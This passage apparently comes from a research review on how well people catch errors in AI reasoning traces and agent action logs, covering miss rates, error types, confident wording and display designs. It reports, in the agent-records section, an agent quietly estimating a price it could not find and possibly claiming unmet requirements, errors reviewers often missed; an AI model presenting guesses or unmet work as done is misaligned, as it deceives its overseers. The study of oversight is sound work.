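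Without measured times, people planning this work have to guess. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a collection of AI-written research drafts, 53 of which still needed a thorough review. At an assumed three working days each, reviewing them would take about 160 working days, or more than seven months of one person's time. According to the paper, three days is more likely to be too few than too many.

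### Length and misses in short answers

Friedman and colleagues tested directly whether people miss more errors in longer texts. Their 24 participants, mostly from the US and UK, worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and public administration. Each judged 15 GPT-5 answers to questions from a modified Watson–Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. A typical question asks whether a statement depends on a certain assumption. Each answer contained a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion, and participants had to decide whether all of it was correct and write down why.

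Eight answers were sound. In the other seven, the team planted an error in the conclusion and left the analysis unchanged. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, with a median of 70, and the team divided them into short, medium and long thirds. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant rejected an answer, with 95% confidence intervals. The figures for sound answers are 100% minus the published acceptance rates, and the last row gives sensitivity (d′), calculated from the two rates above it.

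| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected a faulty answer | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Rejected a sound answer | 29% (15–47%) | 19% (12–28%) | 21% (7–46%) |
| d′ | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The miss rates are therefore about 75%, 46% and 69%. Participants rejected sound short answers slightly more often than faulty ones, so they were not telling the two apart. The paper suggests that medium length may be a "sweet spot", with enough structure to engage a reader but not so much that it overwhelms them.

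That is possible, but the evidence is thin. The intervals are wide, and those for medium and long faulty answers overlap. There were only seven faulty answers across the three lengths, just over two per length on average, so one unusually obvious contradiction among the medium answers could produce much of the effect. The statistical model allowed for some questions being harder than others but not for some participants being better than others, so even these intervals may be too narrow. The study also compared answers of whatever length GPT-5 happened to write for each question, not the same explanation written at three lengths.

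The position of the errors also limits the result. Because the analysis was sound and only the conclusion was wrong, a participant could catch the error by noticing that the last line contradicted the rest. One wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Finding a wrong step halfway through a trace is a different task. The team also didn't record reading times, and even the longest answer, at 150 words, takes only 45 seconds to read at 200 words a minute. Results from texts this short can't establish what happens over 10,000 words. The experiment does show that people with analytical jobs can miss half or more of the errors in texts of 150 words or fewer, so a short trace doesn't guarantee a low miss rate.

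### How misses can grow with length

No experiment has yet covered lengths between those short answers and a hundred-step trace, but some effects of length can be worked out by arithmetic.

The simplest is that readers run out of time. At 200 words a minute, a plausible pace for careful reading, a 10,000-word trace takes 50 minutes. A reader with five minutes gets through 1,000 words, a tenth of it. If the error is equally likely to be anywhere, then:

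miss rate = 1 − (share of the trace read × chance of noticing an error that has been read)

In five minutes, a reader would get through about a tenth of the long trace. If they caught 66% of the errors in that part, as Zhou's students did in what they read, they would find about 7% of all the errors (0.1 × 0.66) and miss 93%. In ten minutes they would still find only 13%. Starting at the top may work especially badly, because the models in *Hard2Verify* usually began correctly and went wrong after a few steps, towards the middle. Skimming covers more of the trace but lowers the chance of noticing an error in any part of it.

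Even a reader with unlimited time has to compare steps with one another, because two steps can each look fine alone and still contradict each other. For example, a tank may hold 40 litres in step 12 of a trace, while the calculation in step 80 wrongly uses 60. Comparing every pair among n steps takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 21 for 7 steps and 4,950 for 100. At five seconds per comparison, 7 steps take under two minutes and 100 steps take nearly seven hours.

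Nobody reads like that, or needs to if they know which earlier steps each step uses. If every step relies on two earlier ones, 100 steps need at most 200 comparisons, or about 17 minutes. But a plain-text trace does not mark those links, and several users in Chen and colleagues' survey said they could not trace conclusions back to their premises. Readers have to remember the earlier steps or search for them, and can easily miss contradictions between distant steps.

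False alarms also become more likely as a trace gets longer. If a reader wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 7% in a sound trace of 7 steps and 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) in one of 100 steps. A reader who rejects nearly two-thirds of sound traces is of little use to an employer, and will probably learn to object less often.

Signal-detection theory gives an idea of how many more errors such a reader would then miss. Take a reader whose sensitivity for a single step is a d′ of 3, which is very good, and who keeps false alarms to 5% of sound traces whatever their length. The longer the trace, the stronger the evidence that this reader must demand before objecting to any one step:

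| Steps in the trace | Pairs of steps | Sound traces flagged if 1% of steps cause a false alarm | False alarms allowed per step to flag only 5% of sound traces | Resulting miss rate for a single faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 7% | 0.73% | 29% |
| 40 | 780 | 33% | 0.13% | 51% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 63% | 0.05% | 61% |

In this calculation, the miss rate doubles between 7 and 100 steps even though the reader never tires, has enough time and is equally perceptive at every step. The figures depend on the chosen d′ and on the assumption that objections to different steps are independent. In practice, objections often aren't independent, since a reader who misunderstands the problem may object to a whole run of steps. Readers can also recheck a suspicious step before reporting it, which removes some false alarms but takes more time.

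Where the error sits in a long text may also matter. Yang and colleagues noticed that a model rewording a correct proof sometimes introduced a subtle mistake inside a long stretch of sound reasoning. They thought such mistakes were harder to spot but did not measure how much harder.

### What software inspection adds

Software engineers have studied the link between reading speed and missed errors for much longer than AI researchers, because they have long read one another's code line by line to find defects before release. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers who logged their time and defects and reviewed their own work as part of a training method called the Personal Software Process.

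Faster reviews removed a smaller share of the defects, even after Kemerer and Paulk allowed for differences in developers' ability. Individual reviews were effective at the usually recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, catching nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code.

Two hundred lines an hour is 18 seconds per line, so 100 lines take half an hour. Zhou's readers took about 12 seconds per step, but their steps were simple sums. A line of code is not the same unit as a step of reasoning, so 18 seconds is only a rough starting point for traces that contain code or calculations. The developers chose their own pace, and careful people may both read slowly and find more errors. If so, telling a fast reader to slow down would help less than you would expect from the figures. The developers were also reviewing their own programs, so they already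 knew what each line was supposed to do, unlike someone reading a model's trace.

People who reviewed at the recommended pace still missed more than a third of the design defects and up to half of the code defects. Allowing enough time to read every step therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will catch every error.

### Making an estimate for a particular kind of trace

A team can estimate checking time more accurately by timing its own readers on traces of at least two lengths than by using published times. Part of the time is fixed, because the reader has to understand the problem and enter a verdict however short the trace is, and the rest grows with the number of steps.

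Suppose readers average 80 seconds on traces of 5 steps and 200 seconds on traces of 15 steps. The extra 10 steps took 120 seconds, so each step takes about 12 seconds and the fixed part is 20 seconds. For 40 steps the estimate is 20 + 40 × 12 = 500 seconds, a little over eight minutes. Multiplying the short-trace average of 16 seconds per step by 40 would give 640 seconds, which is too high because it counts the fixed part eight times.

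The straight-line estimate becomes less reliable the further it extends beyond the measured lengths. Checking longer traces will take more time than estimated if readers have to keep looking back at earlier steps, and less if they start to skim, in which case they will also miss more errors. The team can find out which is happening by timing readers on a few 40-step traces and recording misses as well as times, because a reader who finishes 40 steps in five minutes may have found a quicker way to check them or may have stopped checking.

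It is also safest to allow time for reading the whole trace. Stopping at the first error saves little time when few traces contain one, because readers have to read sound traces, and faulty ones whose errors they miss, to the end. If an error is equally likely to be anywhere, it comes about halfway through on average. If one trace in ten contains an error, stopping early then reduces the average for 100-step traces from 100 steps to 95 when readers catch every error, and by less when they miss some.

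## Allowing for the kind of error

Readers catch some kinds of error far more often than others, so a miss rate measured on one set of errors applies to another set only if both contain similar proportions of each kind. When reasoning contradicts itself, both of the conflicting lines are on the page for readers to point to, but to catch an omission they have to know what should be there and notice that it is missing.

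Zhou and colleagues planted nine kinds of error in their school problems: wrong calculations, miscounts, faulty unit conversions, wrong operators (adding instead of multiplying, say), confused formulas, wrong values from the problem, contradictory steps, invented facts and missing steps. The bakery problem shows how the comparison a reader has to make depends on the kind of error:

| What the reader must compare | Example | Kind of error |
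|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the step itself | 84 − 9 = 65 | Calculation |
| The step and the problem | Step 1 uses 6 trays, but the problem gives 7 | Wrong value |
| The step and the problem | Step 5 subtracts a £4 delivery fee that the problem never mentions | Invented fact |
| Two steps | Step 2 leaves 75 rolls, but step 3 divides 70 into bags | Contradiction |
| The trace and what a full solution needs | The trace stops after step 4 and gives the £45 from sales as the profit | Missing step |

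In the last example, every line of arithmetic is right. Readers catch the mistake only if they remember that ingredients cost money.

In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues charted the scores by kind of error, but they tested only whether the four displays differed within each kind, and found no significant difference for any of the nine. The charts are a poor basis for ranking the kinds by difficulty, because each kind got only about 31 verdicts per display. If all nine kinds were equally hard and students judged 73.5% correctly, the highest and lowest scores for plain text would typically differ by about 24 points by chance alone.

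### Omissions, contradictions and invented details

In a much larger study, *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of error. They recruited 800 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and showed each person a single trace. The trace came with an image and a short description of a social situation, and contained step-by-step reasoning leading to a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

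GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote the original traces. After checking that these were sound, the team planted one error in most of them. For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and edited the text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they reversed a sentence's main claim so that it conflicted with earlier sentences. For an invention, they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the image nor the description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

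The last two columns are calculated from the published rates:

| Trace | Readers who reported an error | Increase over clean traces | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 23.9 points | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 53.5 points | 1.51 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50.8 points | 1.44 |

Even when a trace was clean, 15.5% of readers objected. An omission raised that share by only about 25 percentage points, less than half the increase from a contradiction.

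Participants may have been reasonable not to flag some of the omissions. People often leave obvious premises unstated, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have thought the missing sentence too obvious to mention.

Whether the verdict was right also affected the results. Half the traces ended in a verdict that matched the consensus label in the collection of scenarios, and half ended in the opposite one:

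| Trace | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Readers were more likely to object to all traces, including the clean ones, when the verdict was wrong. Some of those objections may not be false alarms, since a reader may fairly suspect the reasoning behind a verdict that seems wrong. The right-verdict column is therefore easier to interpret, and it is also more relevant to a model that usually gets the answer right. In that column, readers missed 69% of omissions and nearly half of the other errors.

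People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as people who saw an error-free trace (3.12 against 3.23 out of 7), while those who reported an error rated their trust at 1.99. In 27.5% of omission trials, the participant missed the error and rated agreement or trust at 5 or more, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for inventions. The omission figure is higher in an appendix to the paper, at 35% to 42%, but omissions have the highest rate there too.

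The median participant spent 6.8 minutes on the whole task, including the ratings. The paper gives no separate times for the three kinds of error, so it doesn't show whether people search longer when something is missing.

### The effect of a confident tone

Park and colleagues also randomly assigned each trace to hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that") wording. With confident wording, 40.5% of readers reported an error, compared with 47.0% with neutral wording and 50.4% with hedged wording. Average trust was 2.70 for both confident and neutral traces, and agreement barely changed. A team that only asks readers how much they trust the system would therefore miss the effect.

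It is less clear that confident wording made people worse at recognising errors. The three percentages seem to include clean traces, because each is lower than 58%, the average share of faulty traces in which readers reported errors. Confident wording may have made people less willing to object in general, which would have reduced false alarms as well as hits. The drop was largest for omissions, though, so at least some of it came from missed errors. A tester who rewrites traces to plant errors should keep the model's usual tone, since a change in tone could alter the miss rate by itself.

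### Models given the same task

Park and colleagues gave the same traces to six AI models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. The models caught 70% to 94% of contradictions, 50% to 88% of inventions and 30% to 68% of omissions. The results for omissions were also unstable. When the team repeated the question five times for each of 50 omissions, 58% were missed all five times.

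The instructions made a large difference (d′ is again calculated from the published rates):

| Instructions to the model | Clean traces flagged | Omissions flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general question that people answered | 20% | 31% | 0.35 |
| Definitions of the three kinds of error | 20% | 79% | 1.65 |
| An added order to look for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 1.28 |

Definitions made the model much better at telling traces with omissions from clean ones. Telling it to look for a missing premise mainly made it object more often, and it caught fewer contradictions than with the definitions alone (82% instead of 98%). The people in the study had only the general question, so readers who know the three kinds of error might catch more than 39.4% of omissions. Park and colleagues didn't test this, but Braz and colleagues found that developers caught far more security flaws when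 asked to look for them.

Models have the same weakness in other kinds of text. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), three models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. They found 71% to 86% of the wrong entries that researchers had planted, but two of them identified only 10% to 15% of the entries researchers had removed. The largest model identified 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions for every list that was already complete.

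In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight ways of asking a model to check clinical notes against the consultation they recorded. The model scored each flawed note and its intact version separately. It gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when something had been left out. Ties counted as half, so chance is 50%. The best of the eight methods flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions, only slightly more than the 6.5% of intact notes it flagged.

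Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model first list the facts from the consultation and then look for each one in the note. This method still flagged only 24.6% of notes with omissions, along with 2.7% of intact notes. The list gives the checker specific facts to look for, so the improvement supports the idea that omissions are hard to find because they leave nothing in the note to examine.

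### How far the results carry over to technical reasoning

The moral scenarios probably make invented details look easier to catch than they would be in technical work. Park's participants had the image in front of them and could see, for example, that a child mentioned in the trace was not in the picture. Someone who reads an invented theorem or test result may have to search for the source. The contradictions were also within a single short explanation, whereas conflicting statements in a long technical trace can be dozens of steps apart.

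Omissions could be easier or harder to catch in technical work than in moral reasoning, depending on whether the reader knows the field. Technical fields often have explicit rules about what an argument needs. For example, a proof that uses a theorem must show that the theorem's conditions hold, and code that divides by a number must handle zero. A specialist can check each requirement, but a reader who doesn't know the requirements has little chance of noticing a missing one. Moral reasoning has fewer agreed requirements, so even a careful reader may not be sure that a missing sentence matters.

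School arithmetic has a different advantage, because a reader who solves the problem independently can reject the trace without noticing the missing step. Zhou and colleagues accept that their results apply mainly to people who understand the material. They argue that checking is a separate skill from solving, much as reviewing code differs from writing it. They also argue that their display designs should transfer to spreadsheets and medical diagnosis, but they tested neither. Even if the designs transfer, the miss rates may differ, because checking a diagnosis takes knowledge that most undergraduates lack.

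Omissions may not always be harder to find than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but only roughly a quarter to a third of each. Knowing what a message to a patient should contain may have helped them notice omissions. Fox and colleagues call the comparison only indicative because the task and texts differed from their own.

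So when a team tests its readers, it should treat omissions as a separate category and expect them to be hard to find, but it shouldn't reuse the 39.4% figure.

### Weighting miss rates by the actual mix of errors

A team needs to know which errors its AI system makes. Experts can check a random sample of traces and classify the first error in each faulty one, so that every faulty trace counts once.

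How errors are counted can considerably change the proportion of each kind. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. *One note in three* (2026), a related audit of three commercial products, found a much lower share after further checks on each suspected error. Only 6.1% of suspected omissions still counted as errors after those checks, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications.

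Automatic labelling needs similar care. Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify errors in ordinary model outputs, and omissions were the most common kind for all six models, at roughly 56% to 68%. In a follow-up, the labelling prompt flagged errors in 23% of GPT-5.2's own traces, but it had also flagged 20% of the clean traces in the earlier test. Many of the 23% could therefore be false alarms, although two human annotators agreed with 92% of the labels in a sample from the main survey.

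Once the team knows the mix of errors, it measures how often its readers miss each kind, using planted errors if there are too few real ones. It then multiplies each kind's miss rate by that kind's share of all errors and adds the results to get the overall miss rate.

Suppose 60% of a system's errors are omissions, 20% are contradictions and 20% are invented details, and its readers perform like Park's participants:

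| Kind of error | Share of errors | Miss rate | Missed per 1,000 faulty traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 60% | 60.6% | 364 |
| Contradiction | 20% | 31.0% | 62 |
| Invented detail | 20% | 33.7% | 67 |
| All | 100% | 49.3% | 493 |

A test with equal numbers of each kind of error would have given a miss rate of 41.8%, leading the team to expect 75 fewer misses per 1,000 faulty traces. Even 49.3% makes the readers look better at finding errors than they are, because some of their hits come from people who would have objected to a clean trace.

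The table also shows that training or better tools would help most with omissions. Halving the miss rate for omissions would lower the overall miss rate to 31%, compared with 46% from halving the rate for contradictions.

The estimated overall miss rate is not very sensitive to the mix of errors. If omissions were only 30% of errors, with the rest split equally, the rate would be 41% instead of 49%. Classifying 50 real errors gives the share of omissions to within about 14 points, a margin that changes the overall rate by about 4 points. Measuring the miss rate for omissions on 50 independent trials gives a similar margin, but it changes the overall rate by about 8 points. After the first 50 of each, it is therefore more useful to test readers further on the most common kind of error than to classify more errors.

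These weights count every miss as equally harmful. If some errors do more harm, the team can also multiply each row by a harm score, but it should write down the scoring rules first. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same clinical details without written rules, the models agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

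## Choosing how to display the reasoning

A team can change how its AI system's reasoning appears on the screen, even though it usually can't change which errors the system makes. Four recent experiments compared displays by having people look for errors in the reasoning. The results show that a display can save time but make readers miss more errors, and that readers can feel more confident without becoming more accurate.

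### Plain text, steps, code and graphs

Zhou and colleagues showed the same solutions to school problems in four ways. Each of their 125 students used one display for all ten solutions. With the bakery trace, the displays would look roughly like this:

- Plain text: the problem, followed by the five steps as consecutive paragraphs.
- Stepwise text: one step at a time, with buttons for moving forward and back.
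- Code: a line such as "left = baked − burnt" for each step, and a panel with the current value of each quantity.
- Graph: a box for each number, with arrows from the boxes for 84 and 9 to the box for 65.

The three interactive displays also kept the problem on the left of the screen with a short summary of its numbers, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared.

| Display | Right verdicts | Named the faulty step | Average time per solution |
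|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Stepwise text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The improvement in naming the faulty step is better evidence than the improvement in verdicts. Nearly all the solutions were faulty, so students would have given more correct verdicts just by being more suspicious, but suspicion alone would not have shown them which step was wrong. The rate of correct verdicts was 7 points higher than the rate of correct locations with plain text, while the two rates were almost equal with the graph. Plain-text readers may more often have sensed an error without locating it.

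Readers did significantly better on both measures with each of the three interactive displays than with plain text, but the three displays did not differ significantly from one another. The published rank statistics imply that a randomly chosen reader of the graph display gave more correct verdicts than a randomly chosen plain-text reader about three times in four, counting each tie as half a win.

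The time savings are much less certain. Graph readers took 7 seconds less per solution than plain-text readers, and no difference between any two displays was statistically significant. If the published standard deviations of about 41 seconds describe differences between students, the graph's true effect could be anything from 27 seconds faster to 14 seconds slower.

The paper reports a significant difference in time across the four displays, but it gives the same figures (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for verdicts, locations and times. Three different outcomes would hardly ever produce identical figures, so at least two of the three sets are probably copying mistakes. The comparisons between pairs of displays are a safer guide because they vary between outcomes, as expected.

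The graph may not be the main reason for the improvement. Stepwise text, which has no graph, beat plain text by 13 points at locating errors, compared with 19 for the graph. Showing one step at a time doesn't seem essential either, because the code display did not do that and scored about the same as stepwise text. All three interactive displays kept the problem in view, summarised its numbers and used consistent colours. These features are easy to copy, though Zhou and colleagues didn't test them separately.

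Converting a trace into another display can hide its errors. In the experiment, a language model first tagged the facts, steps and calculations in each solution, and a second pass turned the tagged text into a web page. The researchers knew where each error was and tagged it. In ordinary use nobody has marked the error, and a model converting "84 − 9 = 65" might change the 65 to 75. The reader would then see a correct calculation and approve a faulty trace. A team that converts its traces should first test the process with planted errors and check that they remain unchanged.

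Graphs also become harder to use as traces grow. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, asked ten people to try out graphs of a model's reasoning and suggest improvements. Participants complained that boxes full of text were no quicker to read than paragraphs, and that they had to keep dragging large graphs around. One suggested a limit of three or four layers with three to five boxes each, which allows 20 boxes at most. A trace of 100 steps would fit only if each box stood for several steps, and then an error could be inside a box the reader never opens.

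### Highlighted facts

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler change. They had a model restate each question with tags around its key facts, then write an answer with matching tags around the same facts. The screen showed each matching pair in one colour. In the bakery example, the "9 burnt ones" in the problem and the 9 in step 2 would be the same colour.

The 63 student participants each judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with two minutes at most for each answer. The answers came from a pool in which half were wrong. Some students saw highlighted answers and the others saw the same text without highlights, so the wording could not explain any difference between the groups.

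Highlights cut the average time by nearly a quarter, from 62.4 to 47.3 seconds. Students with highlights accepted 84.5% of right answers, compared with 78.8% for students without them. But they rejected only 54.8% of wrong answers, compared with 72.2% without highlights.

The signal-detection formulas show that students with highlights were somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ fell from about 1.39 to 1.14) and much more inclined to accept an answer, right or wrong (c rose from 0.11 to 0.45).

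Readers catch almost exactly the same number of errors per hour with either display. If one answer in ten is wrong, a reader checks 58 plain answers in an hour and catches 4.2 errors. With highlights, the reader checks 76 answers and also catches 4.2. Highlighting therefore has much the same effect as reading faster. A team with far more answers than it can read would catch as many errors with highlights as without, but a team that has to read every answer would miss more errors with highlights.

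### When highlighting pays

Highlights help with right answers and hurt with wrong ones, so their effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If p is the share of right answers, the two displays produce equally many correct verdicts when:

0.845p + 0.548(1 − p) = 0.788p + 0.722(1 − p)

This gives p ≈ 0.75, so highlights raise overall accuracy only if more than about 75% of the model's answers are right. Nguyen and colleagues estimate an average gain of 3.3 points over 17 sets of questions, because the models were right at least 80% of the time on most of them. On SpartQA, a set of questions about spatial relations, every model scored below 75%, and the estimated accuracy fell with highlights for all five models.

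Overall accuracy is a poor goal for a checker, though. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right:

| | Plain text | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers missed | 28 | 45 |
| Right answers rejected | 191 | 140 |
| Correct verdicts | 782 | 815 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| Reading time | 17.3 hours | 13.1 hours |

The highlighted display produces 33 more correct verdicts, but someone who accepted all 1,000 answers without reading them would get 900 right. Overall accuracy counts a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. In this example, highlights lead to 17 more misses and 51 fewer false alarms. Leaving reading time aside, they are worth using only if a miss does less than about three times as much harm as a false alarm. If a miss does ten times as much harm, they are worth using only when more than 97% of answers are right.

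The evidence for the extra misses is also stronger than the evidence for the gain on right answers. If the published standard deviations describe differences between students and the two groups were about equal in size, the rejection rate for wrong answers fell by between 4 and 31 points. The effect on right answers could range from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 18. The 75% threshold is therefore a rough estimate, and there may be no threshold.

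The scoring rule favoured plain text on wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues counted running out of time as a rejection, and students presumably ran out of time more often with plain text, which was slower to read. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Plain-text readers rejected 21% of right answers, including time-outs, so at most 21% of their judgements on right answers timed out. Even if they timed out that often on wrong answers too, and nobody with highlights ran out of time, plain-text readers would still have rejected 65% of the wrong answers they finished judging, compared with 55% for readers with highlights. Time-outs could account for the full difference only if they were considerably more common on wrong answers than on right ones.

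The wrong answers that students accepted suggest why highlights mislead. One question asked how many field goals a football player kicked in the last quarter. The answer highlighted two of them and left out a third, which came later in the passage. In another answer, every highlighted fact was correct, but the model calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. The colours showed which numbers came from the question, but not whether the model had used every relevant number or calculated correctly.

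Highlighting doesn't always make people miss more errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, written reasoning made people significantly more likely to go wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but highlighting in the text did not. The study also found no sign that combining the two made matters worse. Extra misses are therefore a risk to test for, not a certain result of using colour.

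### Plain steps or a plan first

Lim and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to write its reasoning in six ways: a direct answer, plain steps, several attempts with a vote among them, a plan followed by its execution, a series of sub-questions, and a solution that followed a stored template. They then planted one error in some of the solutions.

The third column covers only readers who named a step. The fourth covers every faulty trace, including those where readers missed the error or couldn't say where it was.

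| Layout | Detected an error | Right step, of those who named one | Right step, of all faulty traces | False alarms | Chosen as most helpful (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 60.0% | 58% | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 95.5% | 88% | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Several attempts | 43 of 46 | 73.2% | 65% | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan first | 23 of 24 | 57.1% | 50% | 5 of 26 | 13 |
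| Sub-questions | 24 of 26 | 90.5% | 73% | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 52.2% | 44% | 4 of 23 | 7 |

Readers usually noticed the error in every layout, but readers of plan-first solutions often blamed the wrong step. One possible reason is that plan-first solutions include some things twice. If a plan for the bakery problem had 6 rolls going in each bag, the mistake would appear in the plan and again in the calculation, and a reader might reasonably name either. Lim and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

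The gap between plain steps and plan first is large, but each layout had only six different faulty traces, with about four readers per trace. Three confusing traces could account for all nine wrong locations in the plan-first layout. The answers about the kind of error hint at such confusion. None of the 12 readers who found the right step in a plan-first solution chose the expected kind of error, compared with 10 of 21 for plain steps.

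The false-alarm rates for those two layouts differ by just three verdicts. The study's software logged times, but the paper does not report them, so it is unclear whether any layout was quicker to check.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Zhou and colleagues, whose graph did better than plain text, because the two studies changed different things. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and drew it differently, while Lim and colleagues had the model write new reasoning for each layout. A graph of the bakery trace contains the same five calculations as the text, but a plan-first solution contains extra sentences, perhaps different steps, and an error that somebody planted separately.

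The two studies also used "plain" to mean different things. In the later study, the plain steps were a numbered list of about four items, which is closer to stepwise text than to a block of paragraphs. Readers in the later study also saw the same problem in all six layouts, and that practice left less room for a better layout to help. Together, the two studies support having the model reason in simple steps and then showing how the steps connect.

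### Records of an agent's actions

An agent's trace contains actions as well as statements, so a reader has to check what the agent did, what it found and what it assumed. Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, carries out tasks in a web browser and records each action in text and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review those records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

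Most participants in the first study found the existing display long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong figure. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of those six participants noticed.

The second study tried three shorter summaries of finished tasks:

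- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a written explanation with links to screenshots
- a specification, which listed the requirements of the task and the assumptions the agent had made

People caught 9 of 23 wrong outputs with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the written explanation and 15 of 23 with the specification, based on the published percentages. They took longest with the specification, at 542 seconds per wrong output compared with 427 for the flowchart. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so the differences may partly reflect how hard those tasks were.

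People who accepted a wrong output often said that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". This may explain why a flowchart did badly here, although a graph did well with school problems. A flowchart box labelled "read the reviews" looks fine even if the agent misread them, whereas the boxes for 84, 9 and 65 in a graph of the bakery trace show the mistake.

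For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the specification. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked each to the relevant text and screenshots in the full record. Twelve new participants each judged four outputs with this display and four with the original one. Half the outputs were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per output.

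| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong outputs missed (inferred) | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Sound outputs rejected (inferred) | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when readers caught the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average time over all outputs | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence after catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
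| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The figures in the table are inferred, because the paper doesn't report the number of misses. It gives average times and confidence ratings for errors found, errors missed and sound outputs, as well as overall averages. The overall averages match what you would get if people found 13 errors and missed 11 under each display. If that inference is right, the new display didn't reduce misses, and the small gain in correct verdicts came entirely from fewer false alarms.

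The 41-second saving on errors that people caught is also uncertain. The published 95% interval converts to a range from about 95 seconds faster to 7 seconds slower. Over all outputs, the saving was only 12 seconds, or 5%, partly because people took just as long to approve sound outputs with the new display.

The new display raised participants' confidence most when they missed an error, and left them more confident after missing one than after catching one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly stated that it had met a requirement, participants saw a tick. Participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

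### Why readers' preferences are a poor guide

Asking readers which display they like is easier than testing them, but their answers can favor the less effective one. The clearest evidence comes from the main experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which 204 people made decisions with the help of a model's reasoning. The experiment presented the same argument as either text or a graph and measured calibration, meaning how well people's trust in the model matched whether it was right.

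For verbal questions, graphs improved calibration, especially on harder questions, but people found them more demanding and less satisfying. For visual questions, graphs worsened calibration, but people found them more engaging and helpful. Choosing a display based on users' ratings would therefore have led to worse calibration in both cases. However, participants were deciding how much to trust an answer rather than looking for a wrong step.

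The mismatch that Lim and colleagues report is weaker. Plan first beat plain steps as the most helpful layout by only 13 votes to 11. The preference for structure was clearer, with 31 of the 50 readers choosing one of the three most structured layouts (plan first, sub-questions or template), although readers located errors best with plain steps. Sub-questions received the most votes for making it easy to see where the reasoning went wrong, and readers did locate errors well with them, but sub-questions also had the highest false-alarm rate.

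In the experiment with school problems, students' ratings of the displays mostly matched how well they performed with them. The graph was rated highest for understanding and for finding errors, and students who used it found the most errors. But each student used only one display, so the ratings don't show which one people would choose after trying all four. Preferences still affect whether staff will use a display at all, but they can't replace a count of missed errors.

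### What to choose

For short calculations, a sensible default is to show each step separately, keep the problem in view beside the steps, and show which earlier numbers each step uses. A graph is worth trying if the whole trace fits on one screen. There is no good evidence that having the model write a plan first helps the reader.

The choice is much less certain for long traces, because the experiments on school problems and on the six layouts used only short solutions. Links between steps could be more useful in a long trace, but the designer also has to hide some of the detail. If the display groups steps together, the reader should be able to open every group, and the software should record which groups the reader never opened.

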